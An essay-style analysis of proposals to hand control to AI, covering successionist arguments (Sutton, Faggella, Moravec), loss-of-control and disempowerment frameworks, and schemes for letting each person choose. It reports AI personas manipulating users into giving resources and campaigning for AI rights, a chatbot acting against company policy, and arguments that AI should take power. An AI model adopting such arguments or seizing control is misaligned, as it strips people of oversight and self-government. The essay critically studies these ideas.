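# Voluntary handover of control to AI successors: should each person choose?

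## What would be handed over, and who would decide

In a handover of control to artificial intelligence (AI), humans voluntarily make a lasting transfer of their decision-making power to AI systems. No society has done this. The idea comes from people who expect AI to surpass human abilities and ask whether humans should then keep running their own affairs. Some of them want AI systems to take over, and others oppose this. One proposal lets each person choose, so that those who are willing hand over control and everyone else continues to live under human rule.

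The AI they have in mind is superintelligence, a system far better than the most capable humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including the kind needed to govern. Nobody has built one yet. Most of those who would hand power to it would do so only if it were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals, and respects the limits, that its makers or users intend. This condition is hard to define precisely. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of alignment and related terms, and quotes a passage that raises the question of whether an AI will do things that some people don't want if other people do. An AI that faithfully serves its owner could still govern other people badly.

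Critics often conflate successionism and handoverism, two views that favour AI rule. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, even if this harms human interests or leads to human extinction. Handoverism holds that putting aligned AI in positions of control may best serve human interests. The essayist Scott Alexander drew this distinction in October 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, because he found handoverism plausible and did not want to be mistaken for a successionist. The word handoverism reached a wider public the next month, when the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone who thinks about AI to learn it (Parekh, 2026, *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*).

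### Delegation and the way back

Delegation means letting an AI decide or act while keeping the practical ability to overrule it and take the task back. A handover begins when people lose that ability. This can be hard to recognize, because a formal right to overrule the AI can remain long after anyone could use it.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on the use of AI to support decisions in organisations, borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs every proposal but sees only the options a system has picked out has kept formal authority and may have lost real authority. Speed makes this worse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that a human in the loop guarantees little if the job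 shrinks to quickly endorsing the machine's output. People also trust machines even after a warning not to. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, although they could have taken the wheel.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. The paper divides this ability into four parts.

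- She must be able to set the goal and to *re-set* it, say from growth to safety when she falls ill.
- There must be a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If the statements she gets are misleading, the loop has failed at the first step.
- The arrangement needs what cyberneticists call requisite variety, enough capacity to cope with whatever the world throws at the plan. A market crash on a day when the program cannot trade would show that it lacked this.
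- The goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. They don't if the program earns its maker a commission on bad funds.

Any of the four can fail even if she keeps the right to close the account. However, Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so their definition doesn't specify when delegation becomes handover.

Chin and colleagues call whatever sets a goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a system. The teacher is the entity and her program is the system. A full handover would make the AI the entity as well as the system. Alexander's mildest proposal is a halfway case. It is an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself and not to any president or general. Humans would choose that goal, but nobody could later order the soldiers to drop it. Alexander accepts that this is already a form of handover, much like a state's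 present reliance on the loyalty of its human soldiers, "just more final".

AI could also come to rule without anyone deciding to hand over control. It might seize power against the will of the people who built or used it. Or control might drift to it as people delegate one task after another, each for a decent reason, until they can no longer do without the systems. Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court.

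The common danger is disempowerment, in which humans lose effective influence over their own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a strict test for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if people were healthy, numerous and rich. In the route the paper sketches, humans first transfer important authority to AI, and then human agency erodes. The loss becomes permanent only when people can no longer reverse it. Delegation alone doesn't meet the test, because people may keep their decision rights, the option to replace the AI, and the institutions that could revise the arrangement.

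They express the difference with two quantities. H(t), between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence humans have at time t. Q is a probability. Given some hazardous process F, such as growing dependence on AI:

Q = P(humans keep or regain meaningful influence | F)

A country that lets AI run most of its ministries but could vote it out next spring may have a low H and a high Q. If a country's ministers still decide everything but it is closing the schools that train officials to work without AI, it has a high H today and a worrying Q. Neither number has a calibrated scale. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that H does not specify how influence is distributed among people. That is a big gap for a proposal about individual choice, since H could be high for humanity as a whole while a minority has no influence at all.

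### How much AI already decides

By late 2026 AI systems were making many decisions, nearly all of them delegated by people, most plainly in software. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) dismissed the idea that giving AIs *some* decision-making power is a scandal by pointing to the coding session he had running at the time. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly said on 25 November that an AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a program from end to end is not "running the world". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his statement at length. As a limit, he cited Anthropic's statement earlier that month that it did not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

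The Straits Times reported in March 2026 that AI can shorten the time between finding a military target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, with a human still making the final decision. According to the same article, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Both arrangements count as delegation as long as the human can really say no, which is doubtful when someone has only a few seconds to decide on each target.

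Whether something is delegation also depends on whose position one takes. Chin and colleagues list cases including an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy and a Dutch system that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. The airline can switch off its chatbot and the agency can drop its software, but the applicants can do neither. Control, as Chin and colleagues put it, is always relative to *who* has it and at *what level*, so a delegation that one party can revoke can be a loss of control for another.

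### Three things a person might hand over

The retired teacher's savings belong to the first group, private decisions about money, health or work. If the program invests badly, she lives on less. Her children may object, and her doctor may disapprove of what she lets the program decide about her medicines, but most people would say the choice is hers. Letting each person choose sounds obviously right for decisions like these.

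A person could also hand over a share in common power, such as a vote, company shares or land. Suppose the owners of a block of forty flats are voting on whether to replace the roof. If one owner is tired of meetings and lets an AI vote for her, she hands over only her own vote, one in forty. But if twenty-one owners do the same and their AIs all run on the same company's model, the model's leanings may decide the matter for everybody, including the nineteen who still come to the meetings. *The social consequences of AI delegation* cites measurements that found systematic, reproducible biases in the political and moral leanings of widely used models. Alexander proposes a similar arrangement for whole countries, an assembly in which each citizen's AI, trained on that citizen's views, negotiates and votes on his or her behalf. Citizens can always override the AI and vote directly, so this remains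 delegation as long as they keep checking what their AIs do.

Handing over government binds other people from the start. If a town council lets an AI assign school places, with no way to reverse the decision, the AI picks the school for every family, including those who objected. Parents cannot opt their own child out, because a place given to one child is not available to another. Alexander gives the larger example of a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. If the AI won, it would also govern the people who voted for its human rivals.

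In a personal handover, one person hands over their own private decisions, property or vote. A common handover transfers government over everyone, including those who object. The block of flats example shows that enough personal handovers of votes can add up to a common handover that nobody proposed, so the boundary between the two is worth watching.

### Who decides

Among the statements that Yampolskiy collected is this principle: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It sounds uncontroversial until one asks which humans. Each person might choose separately. A majority might choose for all, through elections or a referendum. Or the developers might settle the matter by default, by building and releasing systems on which everybody else then comes to rely. (Finer divisions are possible: Parekh, in the last part of his series, counts five answers, from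 a single AI through a few laboratories and one or two national capitals to billions of people.)

Developers rarely claim a right to decide this. Amodei, for example, says that there should be no single decision-maker, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers will each settle some of the questions about automating tasks. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that the companies have already made the most important decision, whether to build machines meant to replace people, and ask the public only how it would adjust those machines. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) offers useful terms for this dispute. It calls whatever procedure in fact settles an outcome an "operative decision locus", and calls that procedure a "consent-holder" only if it also meets conditions of authorisation. A company's right to deploy a model is evidence that it has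 control, but not that anyone agreed to that control. The right-hand column below therefore describes who may end up deciding, without claiming that they should.

| | Each person decides | A majority decides | Developers decide by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private decisions** | A saver lets an AI manage her money | A law permits or forbids AI control of medical treatment | A product's settings fix what the AI does without asking |
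| **A share in common power** | An owner lets an AI cast her vote | A law says whether AIs may cast votes at all | A few companies' models shape how millions of AI proxies vote |
| **Government over others** | Each person picks a ruler, so society has to divide | Voters elect an AI president | A company's system becomes so necessary that it governs in effect |

On this grid, successionists favor the bottom row and care little about the columns, since they see the replacement of humans as some mix of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable", as the critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* puts it. The personal-choice view covers the whole left-hand column, but reaching the bottom row would require dividing society. Supporters of a common handover favor the bottom of the middle column, where a majority installs an aligned AI as ruler over everyone. Defenders of retained human control want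 humans to keep control of the bottom row whichever column prevails, though most accept a good deal of delegation in the rows above.

That last camp is broad. Amodei placed himself in it during a public dispute over handoverism that November. The backers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 also belong to it. According to The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and a halt to the race for superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Because the halt would end once those conditions were met, a majority could then decide to go ahead, and the declaration's backers would have to say whether a majority may vote away human control.

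Each view also depends on facts and judgements that the grid cannot settle, and three of these account for most of the disagreement. One is whether people could continue to refuse a handover. Holdouts, the people who refuse when others accept, might keep every legal right and still find that employers, banks and hospitals no longer deal with anyone who lacks an AI. They would need a real exit right, meaning a guaranteed ability to leave an arrangement and the means to live afterwards.

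In a two-world split, an AI-governed society and a human-governed one would exist side by side. This is the only way to give each person a choice of government, but it could fail if one side grows much stronger than the other. An authority strong enough to enforce the terms against both sides might preserve the split, but if that authority is an AI, the people who chose human government would still be living under an AI.

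Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, finds it hard to see how the plans she hears discussed in San Francisco include the consent of most of humanity. Whether asking each person would secure that consent depends on what people could know about a ruler far cleverer than themselves, and on whether anyone can validly agree to an arrangement that neither they nor children born into it could ever undo.

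## The case for AI successors, whatever individuals prefer

Successionism is much older than today's AI. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his verdict that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". Moravec was not gloomy about this. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that automation would push workers out of their jobs, taxes on companies would pay for their pensions, and the retirement age would gradually fall until it reached birth. Voters would presumably have to approve the taxes and pensions, but Moravec took it as given that robots would run the industries that paid for them.

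The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". According to *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023), Sutton expects machines to surpass humans and then succeed them as the force that drives progress, and thinks humans could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for themselves if they manage the change carefully. Truthdig quotes harsher lines, in which he says that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

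Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a small movement around the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He hosts a podcast on how to define and create one, and the episode with Sutton is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US AI policy.

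Faggella opposes harming humans, but that doesn't amount to requiring their consent. A guardian can manage an old man's money kindly for years without asking him what he wants. Some of Faggella's guests went further. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash" and let it steer its own evolution and theirs. Only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. In Samuel's account, neither man mentions asking those left behind. These were private remarks by guests she had agreed not to name, so we can't infer from them how common such opinions are in the laboratories.

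### Greater minds, greater value

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't even imagine, he asks, shouldn't we let it? Written out as an argument, this comes to:

1. What matters morally is the capacity for experience and value, whether flesh or silicon carries it.
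2. AI could have far more of this capacity than humans do.
3. The future should belong to whoever can realise the most value in it.
4. Therefore AI should take over from humans, even if humans die out.

Plenty of people outside the movement accept its starting point. Vox recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page drew on it in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a term that likens a preference for humans to racism, for objecting to digital minds taking over. Even Jan Kulveit, who calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous in his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, thinks that flat denials of AI's moral standing are unsound.

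The claim that AI could have more of what matters is open to doubt because nobody knows whether any AI has experiences at all. A system could outdo humans at every task without feeling anything, and if such a system inherited the galaxy, nobody would be there to enjoy it. A successionist can answer that only a conscious AI would be a worthy successor, but that requires a definition of consciousness and a way to tell whether an AI has it.

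The usual candidates for what to maximise do badly. Maximising complexity, for example, would mean filling the universe with noise by one standard measure, though complexity sounds like a plausible goal because brains and societies are complex. That measure defines the complexity of a text as the length of the shortest program that prints it. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because no program much shorter than the random page can print it.

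In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that doesn't share human goals, would still be morally valuable. This is a better question than whether AIs can be conscious, because an AI might deserve protection from suffering and still make a terrible successor. A good successor would need aims that would be good to achieve, and people would have to establish this before giving it power.

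People would also have to judge a candidate successor while it was talking to them. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He writes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, and that few people would want that model to run the future. A much more persuasive AI would seem like a worthy successor even if it wasn't one.

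Even if a successor passed every test, it wouldn't follow that it should replace anyone. A family doesn't owe its house to a kinder and cleverer family that turns up at the door. Most people would never trade their relatives for strangers with better characters, and many feel the same way about humanity. They want humanity to continue, and they don't think they need to prove that humans are the best possible minds to justify wanting this.

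Successionists reply that biology has also given us a taste for hurting rivals, which decent people work to suppress, so we still have to decide whether to endorse an inborn preference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks instinct settles the matter, but it is weak against someone who has thought about her loyalty to humanity and endorses it, especially as she can act on it without hurting anybody. She asks the successionist only to leave her and her descendants room to live, not to love humanity as she does.

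Loyalty to humanity explains why a person may refuse a handover on her own behalf, but it doesn't show that an AI successor would be bad. Some people say they feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time, and her loyalty gives them no reason to change their minds.

Successionists also need to explain why humans have to make way. Space is large, and a universe with both humans and AI successors would contain more value than one with the successors alone, unless the two compete for the same resources. Successionists therefore have to add that the two will compete, and that all the land and energy humans use could support something better. Faggella's image of the torch leaves this step out, since one torch can light another and keep burning.

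### If replacement is coming anyway

Sutton relies less on the worth of AI than on the claim that nobody can prevent its rise. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps, with the conclusion in the last line:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
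3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore power will pass to AI, or to humans augmented by AI.

Patel accepted the whole argument. Others might doubt its first step, because governments have mostly prevented human cloning without a common government over them. Sutton's side can reply that a better AI gives a state an advantage over its rivals, while a cloned baby does not. The claim about power is also less obvious than it looks, since the most intelligent humans seldom rule the rest. But differences among humans are small next to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't control anything we care about. On balance, the argument makes some shift of power towards AI quite likely in the long run, but it gives no date, and the shift could be twenty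 years away or two thousand.

It also doesn't show that the shift would be good, but Sutton has separate reasons for thinking so. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed beings. Animals and people copy themselves without understanding how their own minds work, whereas the makers of a designed intelligence understand it and can change it. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls this step inevitable and wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But a new stage in the history of the universe may still be a disaster for those who lived in the previous one.

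A more practical version of the argument is that replacement will happen anyway, so people should stop fighting it and make sure it goes well. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. In October 2026, Elon Musk called humanity a "biological bootloader", which fits this view. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system, after which it is no longer needed.

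It is odd to urge people not to resist what they cannot stop, because the advice only makes sense if resistance could at least delay the change or alter its course. In that case, people have more than one real choice. Kulveit says the argument shifts from the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much bolder claim that whatever succession arrives if nobody intervenes will be good. He thinks humans could first become far wiser, individually and together. If they then chose a handover after long reflection, he would regard that as very different from drifting into one through competition.

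Patel pressed Sutton on the same point, arguing that a Russian who wanted change under the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton answered that how people feel about change depends largely on how they rate the present, which he considers "pretty bad". He added that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states.

This last point is serious because it means most people would have less control to lose than talk of "human control" implies. But it supports giving people more influence at least as well as it supports handing the remaining control to AI. Even a citizen who has never influenced nuclear policy can help vote out a government, but she might not be able to remove an AI successor that way.

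Of the successionists discussed here, Sutton comes closest to asking for consent. Towards the end of the interview he said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. He didn't explain how a change can be both inevitable and voluntary. The most charitable reading is that people could choose the details but not the outcome, as a man who must retire at 65 can still choose where to live. Sutton also thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way, since others will want it to go differently and conflict will follow. He was criticising people who want to keep humans in charge, but the objection applies equally well to those who want AI in charge.

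### AIs as our children

Moravec called future machines "mind children" and said that this was why they alarmed him less than they alarmed others. In another remark that Kulveit quotes, Sutton says we don't treat our children "as machines that must be controlled", and that AI will be no different. The argument runs:

1. Humans make AIs, and make them partly in their own image.
2. Those who bring a new mind into the world owe it guidance at first, and later its freedom.
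3. Children rightly inherit the world from their parents.
4. Therefore AIs should inherit the world from us.

The argument about freedom has some force if AIs turn out to have interests of their own. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's claim that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. But freeing someone is different from putting them in charge. Grown children leave home, run their own lives and get one vote each, as their parents do, and their parents do not have to move out. Children usually inherit only after their parents die, and people think badly of an heir who hastens the death.

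Sutton's own account of design weakens the comparison further. Parents have a child without knowing how its mind works, and accept whatever child they get. If AI's makers understand the minds they build and can alter them, they are responsible for how those minds turn out in a way that no parent is. Patel drew roughly this conclusion, and suggested giving AIs the kind of upbringing a good parent would, so that they're honest and refuse to pursue goals that look harmful. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this had never stopped anyone from giving children a good education.

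An engineer who has spent years on an AI model may feel like its parent, but a neighbour who had no part in it and has children of her own may not. In his objection from legitimacy, Kulveit argues that most humans want their own children to inherit the future. Because successionism denies them that, he expects it to succeed mainly by force or trickery.

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. This may concede more than he intended, because if it is a choice, people who see strangers have made no mistake, and the argument gives them no reason to favor succession. A successionist who insisted that they are mistaken, as people once were about foreigners or slaves, would be repeating the argument from moral value, and the family comparison adds nothing to it.

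### Why AI builders find the idea attractive

Kulveit asks why successionism spreads, not whether it is true. He argues that it relieves a painful tension. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control, yet they continue the work and want to think of themselves as good people. Other discomforts add to this one, such as grief at becoming obsolete and the wish to be on the winning side of history. The belief that replacing humans is noble or unavoidable removes all of these discomforts. He expects the belief to be more appealing the closer people are to advanced AI, in time and in their social circle.

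This is plausible, though Kulveit offers it as an interpretation and has not measured it. It also doesn't show that the arguments for succession are wrong, because a person can believe something true because it comforts him. A patient may believe his doctor's good news mainly because he longs to, and still be perfectly healthy. One reader commented on the essay that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same piece about people who warn of AI risk. Successionists can make the same reply, since fear of AI also gives its holders a heroic role.

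Kulveit's account does bear on how much to make of agreement among experts. If many AI researchers came to favour succession, one might take this as a sign that those who know the technology best had seen something the rest of us had missed. It is a weaker sign if the same people had strong private reasons to want it to be true. (Kulveit adds that chatbots can spread such ideas as well, since a persona that claims to be conscious may win more help from its users. So an AI's testimony that it deserves to inherit needs the same discount.)

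### Replacement or transformation

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the label hides a second group. Successionists in the strict sense want autonomous AIs to displace humans, much as an invasive species takes over an island. The other group wants humans themselves to become something else, by merging with machines or by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Torres thinks this is the more common wish in Silicon Valley, and that many of the people who hold it are strongly opposed to AI successionism.

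One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman argues that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for digitising. A story in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) suggests how casually some people talk about this. According to a guest's paraphrase, the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

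Transformation seems to be a matter for individual consent in a way that replacement isn't. One person can choose a brain implant or an upload while another declines, but replacing the species would be consensual only if everyone freely agreed. So if many technologists really want transformation, one might think the conflict with individual choice mostly disappears.

Torres doesn't think so. Torres divides the project into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. A person can accept the first and reject the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view. But Torres finds this view totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources that the posthumans could use. That conclusion is hasty, since societies support many people who produce nothing, usually out of attachment rather than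 calculation. Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei, another of Torres's examples, says in the remarks Torres quotes that ordinary humans should die out. Still, people who declined would depend on the goodwill of beings they couldn't compel. Leaving the form unsigned protects the sister's body from the operation, but it gives her no say over what her sister and a few million others become or do afterwards.

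Transformation may also fail to keep humans in charge. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* uses chess as an example. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but today the human adds nothing. Merging a brain with an AI would become possible long after AIs outperformed people, so by then the period in which a human could add anything would probably be over. Merging would also require so much rewiring that it is unclear in what sense the result would still be the same person's brain. If that's right, people who merge to keep up will still be behind, though by a little less, and they will have been replaced when they had consented only to being transformed.

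### What a refusal weighs

Suppose a successor turned out to be everything Faggella hopes for, and a billion people still said no. If the successor's value is enough to justify the handover, their refusal might be a practical obstacle, which persuasion or compensation could reduce, but it gives nobody a reason to stop. Anyone who thinks their refusal does count against the handover must accept that showing the successor is better isn't enough to justify it. Sutton wants change to be voluntary and also wants people not to resist it, but he can't have both when people do resist.

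A successionist might take a middle position, in which refusals count for something but enough value can outweigh them, though in practice the refusals would always be outweighed. The arguments for succession involve galaxies full of minds, each supposedly as far above us as we are above rodents, and that much value would outweigh even eight billion refusals. Anyone who thinks that people may refuse a successor therefore has to let them refuse a better one too. The argument is then about whether a refusal should bind only the person who makes it or everybody else as well.

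## The case for letting each person choose

If people are entitled to refuse an AI ruler, no matter how good it is, others may have an equal claim to accept one. Supporters of personal choice recognize both claims, and most of their arguments predate computers.

### Whose life it is

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that her own good isn't a sufficient reason. He reasoned that she has more at stake in her life than anyone else, and that she knows her circumstances and tastes better than officials, who have to guess from general rules. He also thought there was some value in her living a life she laid out herself, even if she chose badly.

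Under Mill's principle, nobody may stop the retired teacher from letting a program manage her savings, and nobody may force her sister to use the program, even if it would double her sister's income. The principle looks like a promising settlement because it protects both women.

Mill would probably have tried to talk the teacher out of handing over everything, though. He valued choosing partly because people develop judgement only by using it. He would have used arguments rather than the law, but he made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, and that exception matters for handovers that nobody can undo.

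Mill's point about knowledge also gets weaker as AI gets better. Suppose a program can predict which job, flat or medical treatment a person will be glad of in ten years, and is right more often than she is. A government could then make her follow the program's predictions and claim, correctly, that they are more reliable than hers. The remaining objection is that her life should be her own. Anyone who uses Mill's argument in a world with superintelligence has to rely mainly on that objection.

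Much also depends on what counts as harm. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), separates a strict reading of the harm principle, under which governments may act only against violence and theft, from a loose reading that includes indirect harms. A cigarette billboard, for example, injures nobody directly, but if more people smoke because of it, more people get cancer. A personal handover easily passes the strict test. On the loose reading, opponents can say that each person who hands over control makes it a little harder for the rest to manage without AI. Alexander doesn't think we can do without the loose reading altogether, but he warns that it brings back all the old fights over who may control whom, because almost anything a person does affects somebody else indirectly.

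### Disagreements that don't end

Some disagreements about how to live end when one side learns a fact, but many don't. A monk and a bond trader could agree on every fact about monasteries and banks and still not want to swap lives. If disagreements of this kind are permanent, any single answer forces some people to live by a view they have considered and rejected, and nobody can honestly justify this by saying they would accept the view if they thought harder.

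AI adds new disagreements to the old ones. *AI rights will divide us* predicts that people will disagree over whether AIs are sentient and whether they deserve autonomy, the vote or protection from harm. It says national and even global conflicts are possible. Religion offers a hopeful precedent, because Catholics and Protestants never settled which of them was right but could live together once governments stopped insisting on an answer.

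Religious toleration was an easier case, because a Protestant family can worship next door to a Catholic one without either governing the other. It's also not obvious that overruling someone always wrongs them. People who lose elections live under laws they voted against, and few of them think every such law wrongs them. So a supporter of personal choice has to explain why a handover is different. The best explanation is probably that the losers of an election get another chance in a few years, whereas the losers of a vote on a permanent handover never would.

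### Trying more than one arrangement

Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living, since nobody could know beforehand which would turn out well. His argument applies fairly strongly to government by AI, which nobody has tried.

Suppose there are three possible arrangements, in which humans govern, AI governs, or the two share power. Suppose also that each has a one in three chance of going well, independently of the others. If the whole world adopts one of them, there is a two in three chance that everyone does badly. If a third of the world tries each, the chance that at least one goes well is

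1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

Splitting up doesn't help at the start, because on average a third of the people do well either way. It helps later, when people in failed arrangements can see what worked and copy it or move there.

The argument therefore works only if people can get out of a failed arrangement and the failure doesn't spread to others. A commune can go bankrupt without ruining its neighbours, but a superintelligence with bad aims might not stop at the border of the country that chose it, and would then harm people who had declined to take part. Where that danger is real, the case for experiments supports starting with powers that people can take back, such as the timing of a town's traffic lights, and handing over its courts only much later.

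### Two minorities

A ban on handovers coerces the people who want one, though opponents of a handover often treat a ban as coercing nobody. Suppose 40 people out of 100 want to live under an AI government and 60 don't. A handover for everyone overrides the 60, and a ban overrides the 40. If the two groups can live apart, each under the government it wants, neither overrides the other. The exact numbers don't matter much, because one person who disagrees with the other 99 still has the same claim to run her own life.

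The two kinds of coercion aren't equal. A parliament can lift a ban next year, but a handover may be permanent, so a ban delays the 40 while a common handover could leave the 60 with no chance of changing course. That is a strong reason to be more careful about a common handover than about a ban, but a ban can still do lasting harm. If AI-run medicine could have given a woman of eighty another twenty healthy years, a ten-year ban is effectively permanent for her.

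### Designs for living apart

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the simplest design in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He supposes that a person can imagine any world and live in it, but everybody she puts there has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. If she imagines a world with one queen and a thousand slaves, the slaves leave at once. A member who gets less from a world than she adds to it will leave for one that offers more, so the only worlds that last are those that nobody wants to leave.

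Real people can't create worlds at will, so Nozick replaces these with communities that people found, join and leave as they please. A community may impose strict rules, such as abolishing private property or requiring everyone to pray at five in the morning, provided that its members joined freely and can leave. A minimal central authority stops communities from attacking one another, settles their disputes and enforces the right to leave. An AI-governed town and a town that bans AI could both exist under these rules. Nozick recognised that children are a harder case because they did not choose to join. He thought that they should somehow learn what other communities are like, but some communities exist precisely to keep such knowledge out.

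Alexander's Archipelago gives the central authority much more to do. A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony usually has a charter and asks only people who agree with it to come. A united government, UniGov, bans war between the colonies and keeps an army to enforce the ban. It also acts when one island's pollution threatens another, and it stops islands from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. (With AI on some of the islands this last rule would matter a great deal, since a very persuasive system could empty a neighbouring island without a shot.)

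Anyone in the Archipelago who wants to leave their community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to keep them. The capital has to admit everyone, so a person who leaves always has somewhere to go. People who raise their children in a colony with high taxes and good schools, then move away to avoid the taxes, may still have to pay higher taxes after they leave. Every child attends a class in which a UniGov teacher describes the other islands and explains how to get out, and UniGov enforces fairly strict laws on how parents raise children.

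Slate Star Codex doesn't offer this as a practical plan. There is no chain of empty islands to settle, and the rights to leave that people already have make surprisingly little difference. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. The right to leave an AI-governed country would probably be of little use to a man of sixty whose children and grandchildren were staying.

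In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a possible future in which Earth is divided into zones for machines, zones where humans and machines mix, and zones for humans only. The human-only zones exclude people who have enhanced themselves with technology and machines as intelligent as humans. A woman can therefore leave for a mixed zone and have her mind copied into a computer, but she can't return home in that form.

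Tegmark's zones depend on property rights, which protect humans only as long as the machines respect the property of much weaker beings. Tegmark doubts that they would. His scenario also has nothing like UniGov's classes, so a child born in a human zone would learn about the other zones only if her parents or neighbours chose to tell her.

Exit rights are supposed to help the people who stay as well as those who leave. In Alexander's example, factory owners lose workers to a communally owned factory nearby, then allow a union because they need people to run the machines. An AI government whose robots did all the work would lose nothing when its citizens left, and might even save on their upkeep. The right to leave would still help anyone who used it, but it would give the government little reason to treat the others well. This is a serious weakness in all three designs, because people who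 live under an AI will often want to improve their situation without leaving their homes.

### Aristocrats and factories

Matthew Barnett, who helped to start the AI company Mechanize and says openly that he stands to profit from it, believes that people should think about AI as individuals and not as members of a species. His main example comes from a more pessimistic argument, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), in which the blogger Beren argues that humans wouldn't stay in charge of an AI economy merely because they owned it at the start. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth and ran politics, but it lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Beren says this happened partly because wealth from factories and railways grew much faster than farm rents, and no landowner could have bought a share of every new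 firm in advance.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) accepts that the aristocracy lost its power but denies that its members were necessarily worse off. Many landowners invested in industry and did well. In a reply to Beren's post, he added that aristocrats made their own choices and had no shared interest in keeping everyone else down. A duke who sold a field to a railway company had no duty to justify the sale to other dukes. Similarly, a person today could use AI, invest in it or one day upload her mind, and be better off even as humanity's share of power shrinks.

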